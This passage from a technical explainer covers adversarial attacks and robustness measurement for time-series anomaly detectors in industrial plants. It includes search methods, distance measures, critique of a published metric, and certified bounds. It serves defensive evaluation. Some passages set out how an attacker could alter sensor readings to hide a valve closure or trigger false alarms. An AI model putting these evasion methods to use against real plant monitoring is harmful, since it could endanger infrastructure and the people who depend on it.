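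A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst score can't fall as ε grows. PGD's best score can fall, though, because a run may miss a crossing. If the run at 0.25 fails when a crossing exists at 0.2, bisection moves the lower end up to 0.25 and never searches below it again. The upper end remains valid because PGD found an alarm there. Measuring each successful change is also useful, since the change may be smaller than its budget.

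### Methods that search for the distance directly

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, repeats the first-order estimate until the output flips. Applied to an anomaly score, each step is

(τ − s(x)) · g / ‖g‖₂²

If the score is almost linear, one or two steps are enough. With s(x) = x², the first step from 0.1 lands at 5.05, far beyond the boundary at x = 1, and the method stops. Applying the formula again from the alarm side would bring x back to 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and then 1.003. Taking the square root of the score first gives the exact answer in one step.

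Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, turns the constraint into a penalty. For a detector, one can write it as

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, τ − s(x + δ))

The second term is positive while the score is below the threshold and zero once the alarm is raised, so pushing the score higher brings no benefit. The constant c sets the weight of a missing alarm relative to the size of the change. In the one-reading example, the best δ at c = 0.5 is 0.1, which leaves x at 0.2 and raises no alarm. From c = 0.9 upwards, the best δ is exactly 0.9. The right value of c differs between windows, so the attack also searches for c by running the whole minimisation several times with different values.

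The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the budget during a single run. Each step moves the change along the normalised gradient and projects it back within the current budget. The budget then shrinks to just below the smallest successful change so far if the new point raises the alarm, and grows otherwise. The search therefore crosses the boundary repeatedly, in ever smaller steps, as it drifts towards parts of the boundary nearer the original series. Scionis and colleagues adapt PGD in a similar way and set the starting budget from the first-order estimate. A bad estimate, such as 4.95 instead of 0.9, should matter less here than in DeepFool, because the search continues after the first alarm.

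Cinà and colleagues give each attack an optimality score. A score of 100% would mean the attack always matched the smallest change any of the tested attacks found for the same image. They allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they also searched for the smallest budget that worked. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

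| Attack (on CIFAR-10 classifiers) | Measure | Optimality | Passes per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | L∞ | 62.9% | 60 |
| Basic iterative method | L∞ | 94.6% | 1,988 |
| APGD | L∞ | 97.5% | 1,530 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 62.5% | 1,961 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% | 511 |
| FMN | L2 | 90.8% | 1,996 |
| APGD | L2 | 92.9% | 1,530 |

The figures for FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool come from the benchmark's list of worst performers, so other implementations may do better. Carlini–Wagner also normally runs for much longer than the benchmark allowed. Still, the table shows that a method designed for a fixed budget can compete with direct minimum-norm methods when combined with a search over ε.

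In a newer comparison of seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 image classifiers, Scionis and colleagues found that no attack was always best. They therefore combine several and keep the smallest change any of them finds for each image. On 13 classifiers not used to design the combinations, increasing the total from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised average optimality from 98.8% to 99.6% for L2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% for L∞. These percentages are relative to the best result from the same seven attacks, so a score near 100% doesn't mean that the search came close to the true minimum.

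The settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tuned FMN's loss function, optimiser and step sizes, and found smaller perturbations for 12 robust models. They argue that attacks with fixed default settings make models look more robust than they are. Cinà and colleagues found that two implementations of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2% under L2 on ImageNet photographs, and noticed that the two used different loss functions. With a squared-error detector, an engineer has a similar choice between following the gradient of the score and that of its square root.

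All these methods repeat their work for every window. Jia and colleagues needed four to six hours on a laptop to alter four days of water-plant data, even though their gradient attack takes only one signed step. If gradients took up all that time, 500 steps for each record would take three to four months. An engineer would more likely search from a sample of healthy windows, or train a second network to produce the changes. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network to attack time-series classifiers. The network learns to raise the classifier's loss, and can then move every reading in a new series up or down by ε in one forward pass. The paper reports results comparable to those of iterative FGSM in less time. But the network works at a fixed ε, so finding the smallest crossing perturbation would still require a search over values of ε.

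### Complications in a continuous record

The search must change the record itself and score every window that the change affects, whereas an attack on an image classifier changes and scores a single input. With 12-second windows and a stride of one second, each reading belongs to 12 windows. Searching each window separately could give one reading 12 different values, which is impossible in a real record. Changing 12 consecutive seconds affects 23 windows. If an alarm in any of them counts, the search has to raise the highest of the 23 scores. If the detector averages errors across overlapping windows, the gradient for each reading must include its effect on all the windows that contain it.

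With a forecasting detector, a reading can be both an input to later forecasts and the target of an earlier one. Suppose the model forecasts 0.9 times the previous reading and every reading is 1.0. Each forecast is then 0.9, with an error of 0.1. A search that treats the targets as fixed, as Jia and colleagues' formulation does, will lower every reading, because lower inputs reduce the forecasts and so appear to increase the errors. But the targets fall too. If every reading drops to 0.9, the forecasts drop to 0.81 and the errors shrink to 0.09. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, found the same problem in attacks meant to hide anomalies, where a step computed on the old targets could move the loss the wrong way once the targets had changed.

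Following a gradient that accounts for both roles raises the readings instead. Raising them all to 1.1 increases the errors to 0.11. Alternately raising and lowering the readings by 0.1 works much better, but even this gradient doesn't lead to that change. The errors then alternate between 0.29 and −0.09, and the average squared error is nearly four times as large as when all the readings rise together. The forecasts were already close to the readings, so the gradient contained little information about how to create large errors.

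A gradient search can fail on a detector with memory because the gradient can be zero. In the cumulative-sum example with an allowance of 0.5, the running total starts at zero and stays there for any shift below 0.5, so the gradient is zero over this whole range. One can instead search on a simpler quantity, such as the sum of the last ten errors, and then check the result on the real detector. Jia and colleagues' step increases the squared forecast error, which may not be the fastest way to raise a running total, because positive and negative errors push each total in opposite directions and partly cancel out when they alternate.

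Every trial should replay the record from the same saved state, because the running total carries over from earlier readings. This is difficult on a live detector, where each query changes the total before the next one.

Often, the search can change only some of the readings, because an attacker may control a single data link or an engineer may want to test one suspect instrument. The search then sets the gradient entries for all other readings to zero. If the permitted readings contribute 5 to the gradient's earlier L1 norm of 20, the estimated L∞ distance rises from 0.019 to 0.076. Choosing which sensors to change is harder, as there are 20,825 ways to pick three out of 51. The second network in *ARTA* makes a similar choice among time steps by giving each step a weight between 0 and 1 that applies to all the sensors.

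Valves and pumps are hard to search over with gradients because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a setting, while they actually jump from one setting to another. In the water plant, Jia and colleagues found that most actuators had a gradient of zero, so the signed step left them unchanged. Switching such an actuator may still set off the alarm, and trying each of its few settings would show whether it does.

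### Searching with outputs alone

A searcher who sees only whether an alarm sounded needs one alarming window to start with. This can be a recorded fault or an altered copy of the healthy window, like those that Blakely generates. If the score is continuous, the straight line between the healthy and alarming windows must cross the boundary, and bisection will find a crossing. The searcher queries the midpoint and keeps the half that has one healthy end and one alarming end. Each query halves the interval, so an interval of length 2 shrinks below 0.001 after 11 queries, however many readings the window contains.

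The result applies only to that line. For the pump, a line from (1.0, 0.6) to (1.0, −1.0) crosses the boundary at (1.0, 0.0), which is 0.6 from the starting point. The L2 crossing distance is 0.42.

Bisection can also miss the first crossing on the line if the score doesn't rise steadily. Suppose another pump normally has a flow of either 0 or 1. Its distance-based detector has stored both values and raises an alarm at any flow at least 0.35 from the nearer one. As the flow rises from 0, the alarm sounds between 0.35 and 0.65, stops around the second normal setting, and sounds again from 1.35. Bisection over the range from 0 to 2 tries 1.0 first, gets no alarm, and discards everything below it. It ends at 1.35, nearly four times the distance to the first crossing at 0.35.

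A scan outwards from the healthy window in steps of 0.1 finds the alarm at 0.4 on the fourth query. Bisecting the last step takes seven more queries, so the total is again 11. A scan can still miss an alarm region narrower than its steps.

Decision-based attacks start from one crossing and look for nearer ones. In 2018, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge described an attack that does this by a random walk along the boundary. A later method, HopSkipJump, queries the detector with many slightly shifted copies of a point on the boundary. Comparing the shifts that set off the alarm with those that don't gives a rough estimate of which direction leads further into the alarm region. HopSkipJump takes a step in that direction and then bisects back towards the original window, which usually brings it to a nearer point on the boundary.

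Some queries may have worse consequences than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts HopSkipJump and similar attacks to this case by sampling more often on the side of the boundary where queries are less harmful and adjusting the weights of the outcomes to compensate. In its example, the system flags the original image. In a search for false alarms, the successful queries are flagged instead, and each one may alert an operator if the system is live.

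Another approach searches for the direction in which the healthy window can be moved the shortest distance before the alarm first sounds. It gradually adjusts the direction to shorten this distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) improves such searches by using gradients from surrogate models to find promising directions.

If the detector also reports its score, one can estimate the gradient by changing each reading slightly in turn and measuring the effect. For 612 readings, this takes 613 queries, including one for the original window. Changing many readings at once in random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that an attack's gradient estimates are inaccurate with few queries and improve with more. Rounding can make the method fail. If the detector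 reports scores to two decimal places, raising a reading with a gradient entry of 1 by 0.001 will often leave the reported score unchanged.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next query. *GRAPE* (2026), a method of this kind, evaluates attacks by the number of queries before the first success and the success rate within a fixed number of queries. These measures show how quickly an attack finds any crossing perturbation, but not how small that perturbation is.

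Surrogate models save queries to the real detector by moving most of the search to a copy of it. Baronov and colleagues say that the surrogate should have the same training data as the real detector and, ideally, a similar architecture and settings. In a minimum-distance search, the smallest change for the surrogate puts the window exactly on the surrogate's boundary, so the real detector may not flag the window if its threshold is even slightly higher. It is safer to take only the direction from the surrogate and bisect along it with the real detector.

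### Why the result is only an upper bound

As with the fixed-budget tests, the distance found by any of these searches is only an upper bound. A smaller crossing perturbation may exist in a direction the search did not cover, and ruling that out requires a proof.

A search gives only an upper bound on the distance, which matters when comparing detectors. If searches return a distance of 0.3 for one detector and 0.2 for another, the first one's true distance could still be 0.1. Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for classifiers that has the same weakness. They reject a new model if a quick search already puts its robustness curve below the curve that a full search gave for an older model, because more passes can only lower the new model's curve. But the older model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it too.

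They also warn that their attacks, which all rely on gradients, can't faithfully evaluate models with hidden gradients or with parts that lack usable ones. Time-series detectors with rounded scores or running totals can have the same problem.

If a search fails or returns a surprisingly long distance, several checks can help to tell a distant boundary from a faulty search:

- Remove the limit on size. A reconstruction detector should raise an alarm after some absurdly large change. Cinà and colleagues record each attack's success rate without a limit because failures there suggest that something is wrong with the attack.
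- Run the same code on a detector with a known answer, such as a Mahalanobis or PCA score, and compare the result with the formula.
- Compare a few gradient entries with the change in score when those readings move slightly. If the gradient is close to zero, search on the square root of the score or on the errors themselves.
- Plot the score after each step. A score that is still climbing at the end needs more steps, and one that jumps up and down probably needs smaller ones.
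- Add random starts and at least one different attack, and keep the smallest crossing perturbation for each window.
- Try random noise and a black-box search at the same size. If either sets off the alarm where the gradient search failed, the gradient is misleading.
- Check the software's defaults. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD's L1 optimality fell from 90.9% to 26% in one library, which made five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. Many implementations also return the last change they tried, even if an earlier one was better.
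- Score the final window again with the complete detector, using the same scaling, overlapping windows, starting state and alarm rule as in operation.

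## How should the size of a crossing perturbation be measured?

As the pump example showed, the smallest change by one measure may not be the smallest by another, and the measures can differ far more in a large window. Suppose a detector reads windows of 12 seconds from 51 sensors, as in the water plant, with all readings in standardised units. Here are three possible changes to one window:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | Readings changed (L0) | Sensors changed |
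| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every reading moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.47 | 612 | 51 |
| One sensor moves by 0.5 for all 12 seconds | 0.5 | 1.73 | 12 | 1 |
| One reading moves by 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

The first change is the smallest under L∞, the second under L2 and the third under L0. A detector can also do well by one measure and badly by another. Scionis and colleagues point out that an image classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few.

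*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) describes the ideal measure for images as one that matches how easily a person would notice the change, and treats the norms as substitutes. Nobody watches a plant's 51 sensor signals that closely, so there it makes more sense to choose the measure by what might cause the change.

L∞ suits questions about calibration. If every instrument is accurate to within 0.1, the combined error is at most 0.1 under L∞. If the true crossing distance is above 0.1, then instrument error alone can't set off the alarm. A distance below 0.1 is harder to interpret, because the crossing may need all 51 instruments to err in one particular pattern.

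The L2 norm of a lasting shift grows with the window's length, so one can compare detectors with different window lengths by measuring the change over the whole record rather than over each window. Overlapping windows must then share the same change at each time step, a condition that *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also sets for its attacks on forecasting models.

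Counting changes suits questions about what an attacker can access, but the answer depends on whether the count is of readings, sensors or time steps. Altering one sensor for 12 seconds changes 12 readings, as does altering 12 sensors for one second, but the latter requires control of 12 sensors instead of one. *ARTA* selects whole time steps, so its changes can be limited to a few moments and still involve every sensor in the plant.

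### Noise and operating range

Standardised units put all the sensors on one scale, but a sensor's standard deviation can come mostly from real changes in the quantity it measures or mostly from noise. Suppose a tank level varies widely, with a standard deviation of 100 mm and sensor noise of 1 mm. A controller holds a pressure almost constant, so nearly all of its 2 kPa standard deviation is noise. A sudden change of 0.1 standard deviations is 10 mm for the level, which is ten times the noise and easy to see on a plot. For the pressure, it is 0.2 kPa, about a tenth of the noise.

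Dividing each change by the sensor's noise level helps show whether a disturbance could pass for ordinary sensor noise. For a shift in how the plant runs, dividing by the sensor's operating range is better. A valve that never moved in the training data needs separate treatment, because its range and standard deviation are both zero and can't be used as divisors.

Blakely scales his perturbations to the range of each channel. He argues that a single limit for all channels makes sense only if they all measure the same quantity in the same units. In his simulated chemical process, the limits on how fast a channel may change run from 0.053 to 275.67 per second, a factor of about 5,200. But the process description gives limits on the values of only two of the simulator's 53 channels. The other 51 use the observed range plus padding, so a calm stretch of data would give narrow ranges and make the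 same change measure as larger. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) scales its limits by each channel's variance, and drops the scaling once the inputs are normalised.

### Smoothness

None of the norms depends on the order of the changes in time. Adding 0.1 to a sensor's readings for 12 seconds has the same L∞, L2 and L0 sizes as alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 over the same period. The constant shift could be a slight miscalibration, but few physical processes would produce the sawtooth. The sum of squared differences between consecutive changes distinguishes the two, since within the window it is 0 for the shift and 0.44 for the sawtooth.

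*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows why smoothness can matter more than L2 norm. On photographs, its smoothed version of the Carlini–Wagner attack produced a change with a larger L2 norm than the original attack did, yet the change was invisible even under magnification. The crystal-collimator study requires the altered input to change smoothly as new data arrive, and counts a flip as spurious if it doesn't outlast a single update of the window.

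Smoothness can't replace a norm, because a constant shift of any size is perfectly smooth. Requiring smooth changes can also favour some detectors. Blakely's change-point detector scores how fast each channel is changing. When he shifted channels of the real plant by a constant amount, it did not separate altered readings from normal ones at any of the four severity levels, while the best of his classical detectors flagged essentially all the altered readings at the second level. In a test that allowed only smooth changes, the change-point detector would have very long crossing distances only because the test excludes most of the changes it responds to.

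### Dynamic time warping

Norms compare readings taken at the same moment, so a short delay can count as a large change. Suppose a sensor that takes one reading per second records a pulse as 0, 3, 0, 0. If the pulse arrives one second late, the readings are 0, 0, 3, 0. Two readings have changed by 3, so the L2 distance is √18, or about 4.24, while deleting the pulse gives a distance of only 3.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) first aligns the two series in the way that makes them most similar. It can match one reading with several consecutive readings in the other series, as long as it starts at both beginnings, finishes at both ends, never goes backwards and skips nothing. A table of running costs gives the best alignment. The entry for original reading xᵢ and altered reading zⱼ is

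C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

and the DTW distance is the square root of the last entry. For the delayed pulse, the table is:

| Original reading | Altered: 0 | Altered: 0 | Altered: 3 | Altered: 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

The path matches the first zero in the original series with the first two in the altered series, then the two pulses with each other, then the remaining zeros, so the distance is 0. Deleting the pulse still gives a distance of 3, since the original pulse can only match zeros.

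A delay doesn't always have a DTW size of zero, because DTW must match the first points of the two series to each other, and likewise the last points. If a tank level rises by 1 unit a second for 100 seconds, a one-second delay has an L2 size of 10 and a DTW size of 1.41, which comes from a mismatch of 1 at each end. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a small distortion in time increases a norm distance from 0.2 to 1.4 while the DTW distance stays at 0.2. The paper studies attacks on anomaly detectors, including those that cause false alarms on healthy input, and derives certified radii in DTW distance.

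The DTW distance between two series can't exceed their L2 distance, because matching each reading with the one at the same moment is always a permitted alignment. The crossing distance is therefore never longer under DTW than under L2. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that the set of inputs within any given distance of a series is strictly larger under DTW than under L2. They also argue that L2 is a poor guide to similarity. In their experiments on classifiers, some altered series were further from their originals in L2 than series from two different classes were from each other.

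DTW has drawbacks for monitoring a plant. A delay can be the fault, as when a valve opens too late, but the DTW distance would be almost zero. Without a limit on the warping, a one-second pulse also matches a ten-second pulse exactly. Users therefore often allow matches only between readings a few steps apart.

With several sensors, the DTW size of a change depends on whether the sensors share an alignment. Belkhouja and colleagues use one alignment for all channels. Suppose two sensors record the same pulse of 3 at the same moment. Delaying both by one second has an L2 size of 6 and a DTW size of 0. Delaying only one has a size of 4.24 under both measures, because no shared alignment can match both sensors at once. A shared alignment therefore gives a small size when the whole process runs late and a large size when one sensor shifts relative to the rest. Aligning each sensor separately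 would give both delays a size of 0.

Searching under DTW is also slower. DTW fills a table of T² entries for a window of T steps, and the best alignment changes as the search alters the window. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid recomputing the alignment by choosing one at random and keeping it fixed. The total distance along any one alignment is at least the DTW distance, so the result is again an upper bound.

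### Empirical robustness and the Murcia study

Another option is to divide the size of the change by the size of the original input. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for attacks and defences, calls the average of this ratio empirical robustness:

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖, summed over the inputs i in I

Here I is the set of inputs that the attack flipped, |I| is their number, and the norm is L2 by default. A value of 0.1 means that the successful changes had, on average, a tenth of the norm of their inputs.

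Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), a team led from the University of Murcia, brought this measure to industrial anomaly detection in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*. They altered anomalous windows until the model classified them as normal, which is the opposite of searching for false alarms.

Their data came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Each window held 260 standardised values, covering 52 variables over five time steps. They tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series step by step, and a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), which applies small filters along the time axis. Both were classifiers trained on labelled examples of normal operation and of the different anomalies, so neither had an anomaly score with an adjustable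 threshold.

The attack was a version of the basic iterative method with a step size of 0.005. It stopped altering a window as soon as the model classified it as normal, or after 100 iterations if that never happened.

The team did not count every flip as a success. Suppose an attacker closes the valves that supply a district with water, and the search alters the valve readings to disguise the attack. If the changes open the valves again, the attack no longer does any harm and the model correctly labels the window normal. The team therefore trained two "support models", a random forest and XGBoost (both combine many decision trees), to separate normal from anomalous windows. They removed any altered window that both support models classified as normal, assuming that it had become truly normal.

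| | LSTM | 1D-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous windows attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Windows flipped to normal | 2,652,192 | 3,007,479 |
| Left after the support models' check | 2,382,082 | 2,545,456 |
| Reported empirical robustness | 0.601 | 1.110 |

They concluded that the 1D-CNN was about twice as robust. They suggested this may be because it had more parameters (12,597 against 2,453) and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. With only one model of each type, the experiment can't separate the effects of parameter count and dropout.

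The support models are a sensible but imperfect filter. They were less accurate than the detectors they were used to check, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.78 and 0.84 against 0.93 and 0.98. A change that fools the detector may also fool the support models, in which case the filter removes a real success. The team acknowledges that other support models could give different results.

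Perales Gómez and colleagues report that without the filter both models would have looked about twice as robust. This is surprising, because the filter removed only 10% of the LSTM's flipped windows and 15% of the 1D-CNN's. Even if those windows had the highest ratios, removing them would lower the median only to the 45th and 42nd percentiles of the original lists. Either the ratio rises very steeply around the middle of the lists, or the two figures are different kinds of average.

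### Problems with the ratio

The formula for empirical robustness is a mean, but 0.601 and 1.110 are medians. The median is the better choice, since the team had to leave extremely large ratios out of its plot to make the rest readable. Standardising the data causes these extremes, because a window in which every sensor is close to its average then has a norm close to zero. Changing every reading in a window by 0.3 gives a ratio of 6 if the readings are all 0.05, but only 0.15 if they are all 2.0. Image pixels rarely cause this problem, because few photographs are almost entirely black. Healthy sensor windows are often close to average, so the ratio is even less suitable for a search that starts from them.

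The ratio can make a small change look large. It equals the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square value of the original window. The attack could move no reading by more than 100 × 0.005, or 0.5 standard deviations, so the root-mean-square change was also at most 0.5. A ratio of 1.11 therefore requires an original root-mean-square value of at most 0.5/1.11, or 0.45, and at least half of the 1D-CNN's counted windows were this close to the average. The paper describes 1.11 as a perturbation of 111% of the original sample, which sounds as though the attack had to replace the signal.

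The ratio also ignores the windows that the attack failed to flip. The attack flipped 75% of the windows for the 1D-CNN and 66% for the LSTM, so the 1D-CNN, supposedly the more robust model, was easier to fool within the search limit. The two ratios come from different sets of windows, and the gap between them may partly reflect how large those windows were to begin with. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* also averages over successes only, on the grounds that "distortion makes no sense for a failure", but it reports the success rate too.

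The failures can't simply be added to the ratio afterwards. A limit of 0.5 per reading allows a ratio of up to 5 for a window with a root-mean-square value of 0.1 but only 0.25 for one with a value of 2, so there is no common ratio that all the failures exceeded.

As a cross-check, Perales Gómez and colleagues computed CLEVER scores, which use the model's gradients to estimate a lower bound on the L2 crossing distance. The median was 0.023 for the LSTM and 0.046 for the 1D-CNN, again a ratio of about one to two. However, the attack was too coarse to test distances this short, because moving all 260 readings by a single step of 0.005 already produces an L2 length of 0.08.

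### What to report

Reporting the crossing distance itself, under a stated norm and scale, avoids the division. It also allows failed searches to be included, since a window that the search never flipped has, as far as anyone knows, a distance above the search limit. Suppose two detectors are each tested on ten windows with a search limit of 0.5. For detector A, the search flips four windows, at distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15, and fails on the other six. For detector B, it flips all ten, at distances between 0.3 and 0.5.

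| Statistic | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over flipped windows | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Median over all windows | above 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Shortest distance | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share flipped at a budget of 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Share flipped at a budget of 0.5 | 40% | 100% |

B looks four times as robust as A by the mean over flipped windows, but less robust by the median. An engineer worried about slight sensor drift should prefer B, but one who expects larger disturbances might prefer A. A single number would obscure this choice, so a report should give the share of windows flipped at each budget, along with the median, some low quantiles and the number of windows that never flipped.

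The low quantiles are especially important in a search for false alarms, because the windows nearest the boundary are the first to cross. If a detector scores one window per second, the nearest 1% is 864 windows a day. An operator can learn more about nuisance alarms from the distances of these windows than from the median distance.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve of successes against budget until every input has flipped. If that is impractical, it accepts a stated cut-off beyond which a flip counts as a failure. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) builds such curves by using minimum-norm attacks or by bisecting over the budget. For an anomaly detector, the curve should start at the false-alarm rate, since healthy windows that already raise an alarm have a crossing distance of zero.

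When fewer than half the windows flip, the median distance is known only to exceed the limit. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) leaves such cases out of its plots of median distances. The median can also depend heavily on the search. In the same paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a median L2 distance of 3.24 for one defended classifier of handwritten digits, while the paper's new attack gave 1.15. A report should therefore name the attack, its settings and its limit next to every distance.

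Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a single budget by using the area under the curve of surviving inputs. The area up to a fixed limit equals the mean distance when every failure is counted at the limit. For the two detectors above, it is 0.34 for A and 0.39 for B. These similar values don't show that some of A's windows are six times closer to an alarm than any of B's.

### The same false-alarm budget for every detector

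Raising the alarm threshold can increase crossing distances and never reduces them, because any change that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one. For the two sensors with a correlation of 0.9, lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold on the Mahalanobis score from 9.21 to 13.82. The L2 crossing distance from the centre then grows from 0.96 to 1.18. The detector would look 22% more robust, although its model of the plant is unchanged and it misses more real faults.

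Each detector in a comparison therefore needs a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate on the same healthy data. The Murcia study did not match false-alarm rates, because each classifier chose the most likely class. The bias is reversed when anomalous windows are changed until they are classified as normal, as in that study, because a model that labels windows anomalous more readily is harder to push back to normal. This could explain some of the 1D-CNN's apparent advantage.

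Blakely derives the false-alarm budget from the workload and fixes it before looking at any results. With one decision every 30 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. The workload at a given rate also depends on how often the detector produces a score. His LSTM produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample, so it raises far fewer false alarms at the same rate.

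An exact match may not be possible either, because the false-alarm rate jumps each time the threshold passes the score of a healthy sample. With 102 healthy samples, each jump is about 1%. Blakely uses the last jump that stays within the budget. One of his detectors, PCMCI+, gave only about 11 different scores to some 11,500 normal samples, so he left it out of comparisons at fixed budgets. He also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, which he lists as a limitation. A detector that fits its training data very closely gives those data unusually low scores, which would make its threshold too low and its crossing distances too short. Setting the threshold on separate healthy data avoids this problem.

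Even at a matched budget, a detector can have long crossing distances because it responds to very little. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* found a similar problem with relative scores. Under added noise, a simple linear forecaster kept 101.3% of its ability to rank anomalies above normal data, while an LSTM autoencoder kept about 97%. But the linear model had scored only 0.55 on clean data, where 0.5 is chance, and the autoencoder still scored higher with noise, at 0.607 against 0.555.

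## What can be proved about perturbations too small to cause an alarm?

A successful search gives only an upper bound on the crossing distance, the size of the smallest change that sets off the detector. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists. Ruling out every change below a certain size requires a proof that covers all of them at once. That size is called a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the crossing distance.

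### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

The simplest argument needs one number, L, which is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. For any change δ,

s(x + δ) ≤ s(x) + L‖δ‖

An alarm needs a score of at least τ, so every crossing perturbation must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ (τ − s(x)) / L

The numerator is the margin. The window used earlier to illustrate gradients scored 0.62 against a threshold of 1.00, so its margin is 0.38. If L is 10, no change with an L2 length below 0.038 can set off the alarm. If a search finds a change of length 0.11 that reaches the threshold, the smallest change that does so has a length between 0.038 and 0.11. A better search could lower the upper bound, and a smaller valid L would raise the lower bound.

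The first-order estimate for this window, 0.095, falls inside the interval, but it isn't a lower or an upper bound because it uses the slope at the window itself, which is 4. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere the change might lead. The CLEVER scores in the Murcia study have a similar weakness because they rely on a sample of slopes.

A squared-error score has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope keeps growing with the error, but its square root often has one. For the pump, the square root has L = 1, and the bound is √0.5 − √0.08 = 0.42, which is exactly the L2 crossing distance. For the two correlated sensors, the bound can be loose. The readings (0.4, −0.4) and (1.74, 1.74) have the same score, so they get the same bound, 0.39. The first reading is that far from the boundary, but the second is 0.76 away.

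The bound can be even looser for a detector with memory. For the cumulative-sum detector with a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5, a change to the last 100 residuals can raise the total by up to √100 = 10 times the change's L2 length. The bound is therefore 5/10 = 0.5, while the true distance is 3.16. The gap arises because L doesn't account for the allowance, which the detector subtracts at every step.

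For a neural network, multiplying together the largest stretch each layer can produce gives an upper bound on L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, describe this product as quick to compute but usually far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged. Brau and colleagues also note that standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no Lipschitz constant because they can stretch small changes without limit, so the method doesn't apply directly to detectors built on them.

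An alternative is to build the network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, which guarantees that L is at most 1. Béthune, Novello and colleagues built an anomaly detector this way in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) and tested it on tabular data and images, but not on time series. They trained its score to approximate the distance to the edge of the normal data. If the approximation were perfect, the certified radius would equal the crossing distance.

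They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input (50% is chance). Because L is known, they could calculate the lowest AUROC that any attack of a given L2 size could cause. These are the averages when each class in turn served as the normal one, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| L2 size of the change | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
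| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 0.03 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.06 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.14 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.28 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The calculation lets the attacker alter normal and anomalous images at the same time, so it covers false alarms but doesn't report them separately. Before any attack, the detector was only slightly better than chance on the photographs, and it did little better on larger pictures of cats and dogs, with an AUROC of about 55%. A guarantee about a score this low has little value, and the same problem may arise with time series windows that contain hundreds of readings.

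### Smoothing the score with noise

Randomised smoothing gives a bound without any information about the network's slopes. It replaces the detector's score with a new one:

1. Make many copies of the window and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every reading.
2. Score each noisy copy with the original detector.
3. Take a percentile of these scores, such as the median, as the smoothed score. Raise the alarm if it exceeds τ.

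Moving the original window by an L2 distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the scores can't change much. For Gaussian noise, the new median can be no higher than the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the old scores, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If a share q of the noisy copies score below the threshold, with q above one half, the certified radius is therefore

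r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

With σ = 0.5 and q = 84%, the radius is 0.5, because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 1 about 84% of the time. The formula holds for any detector, including the worst case, in which the alarm boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change.

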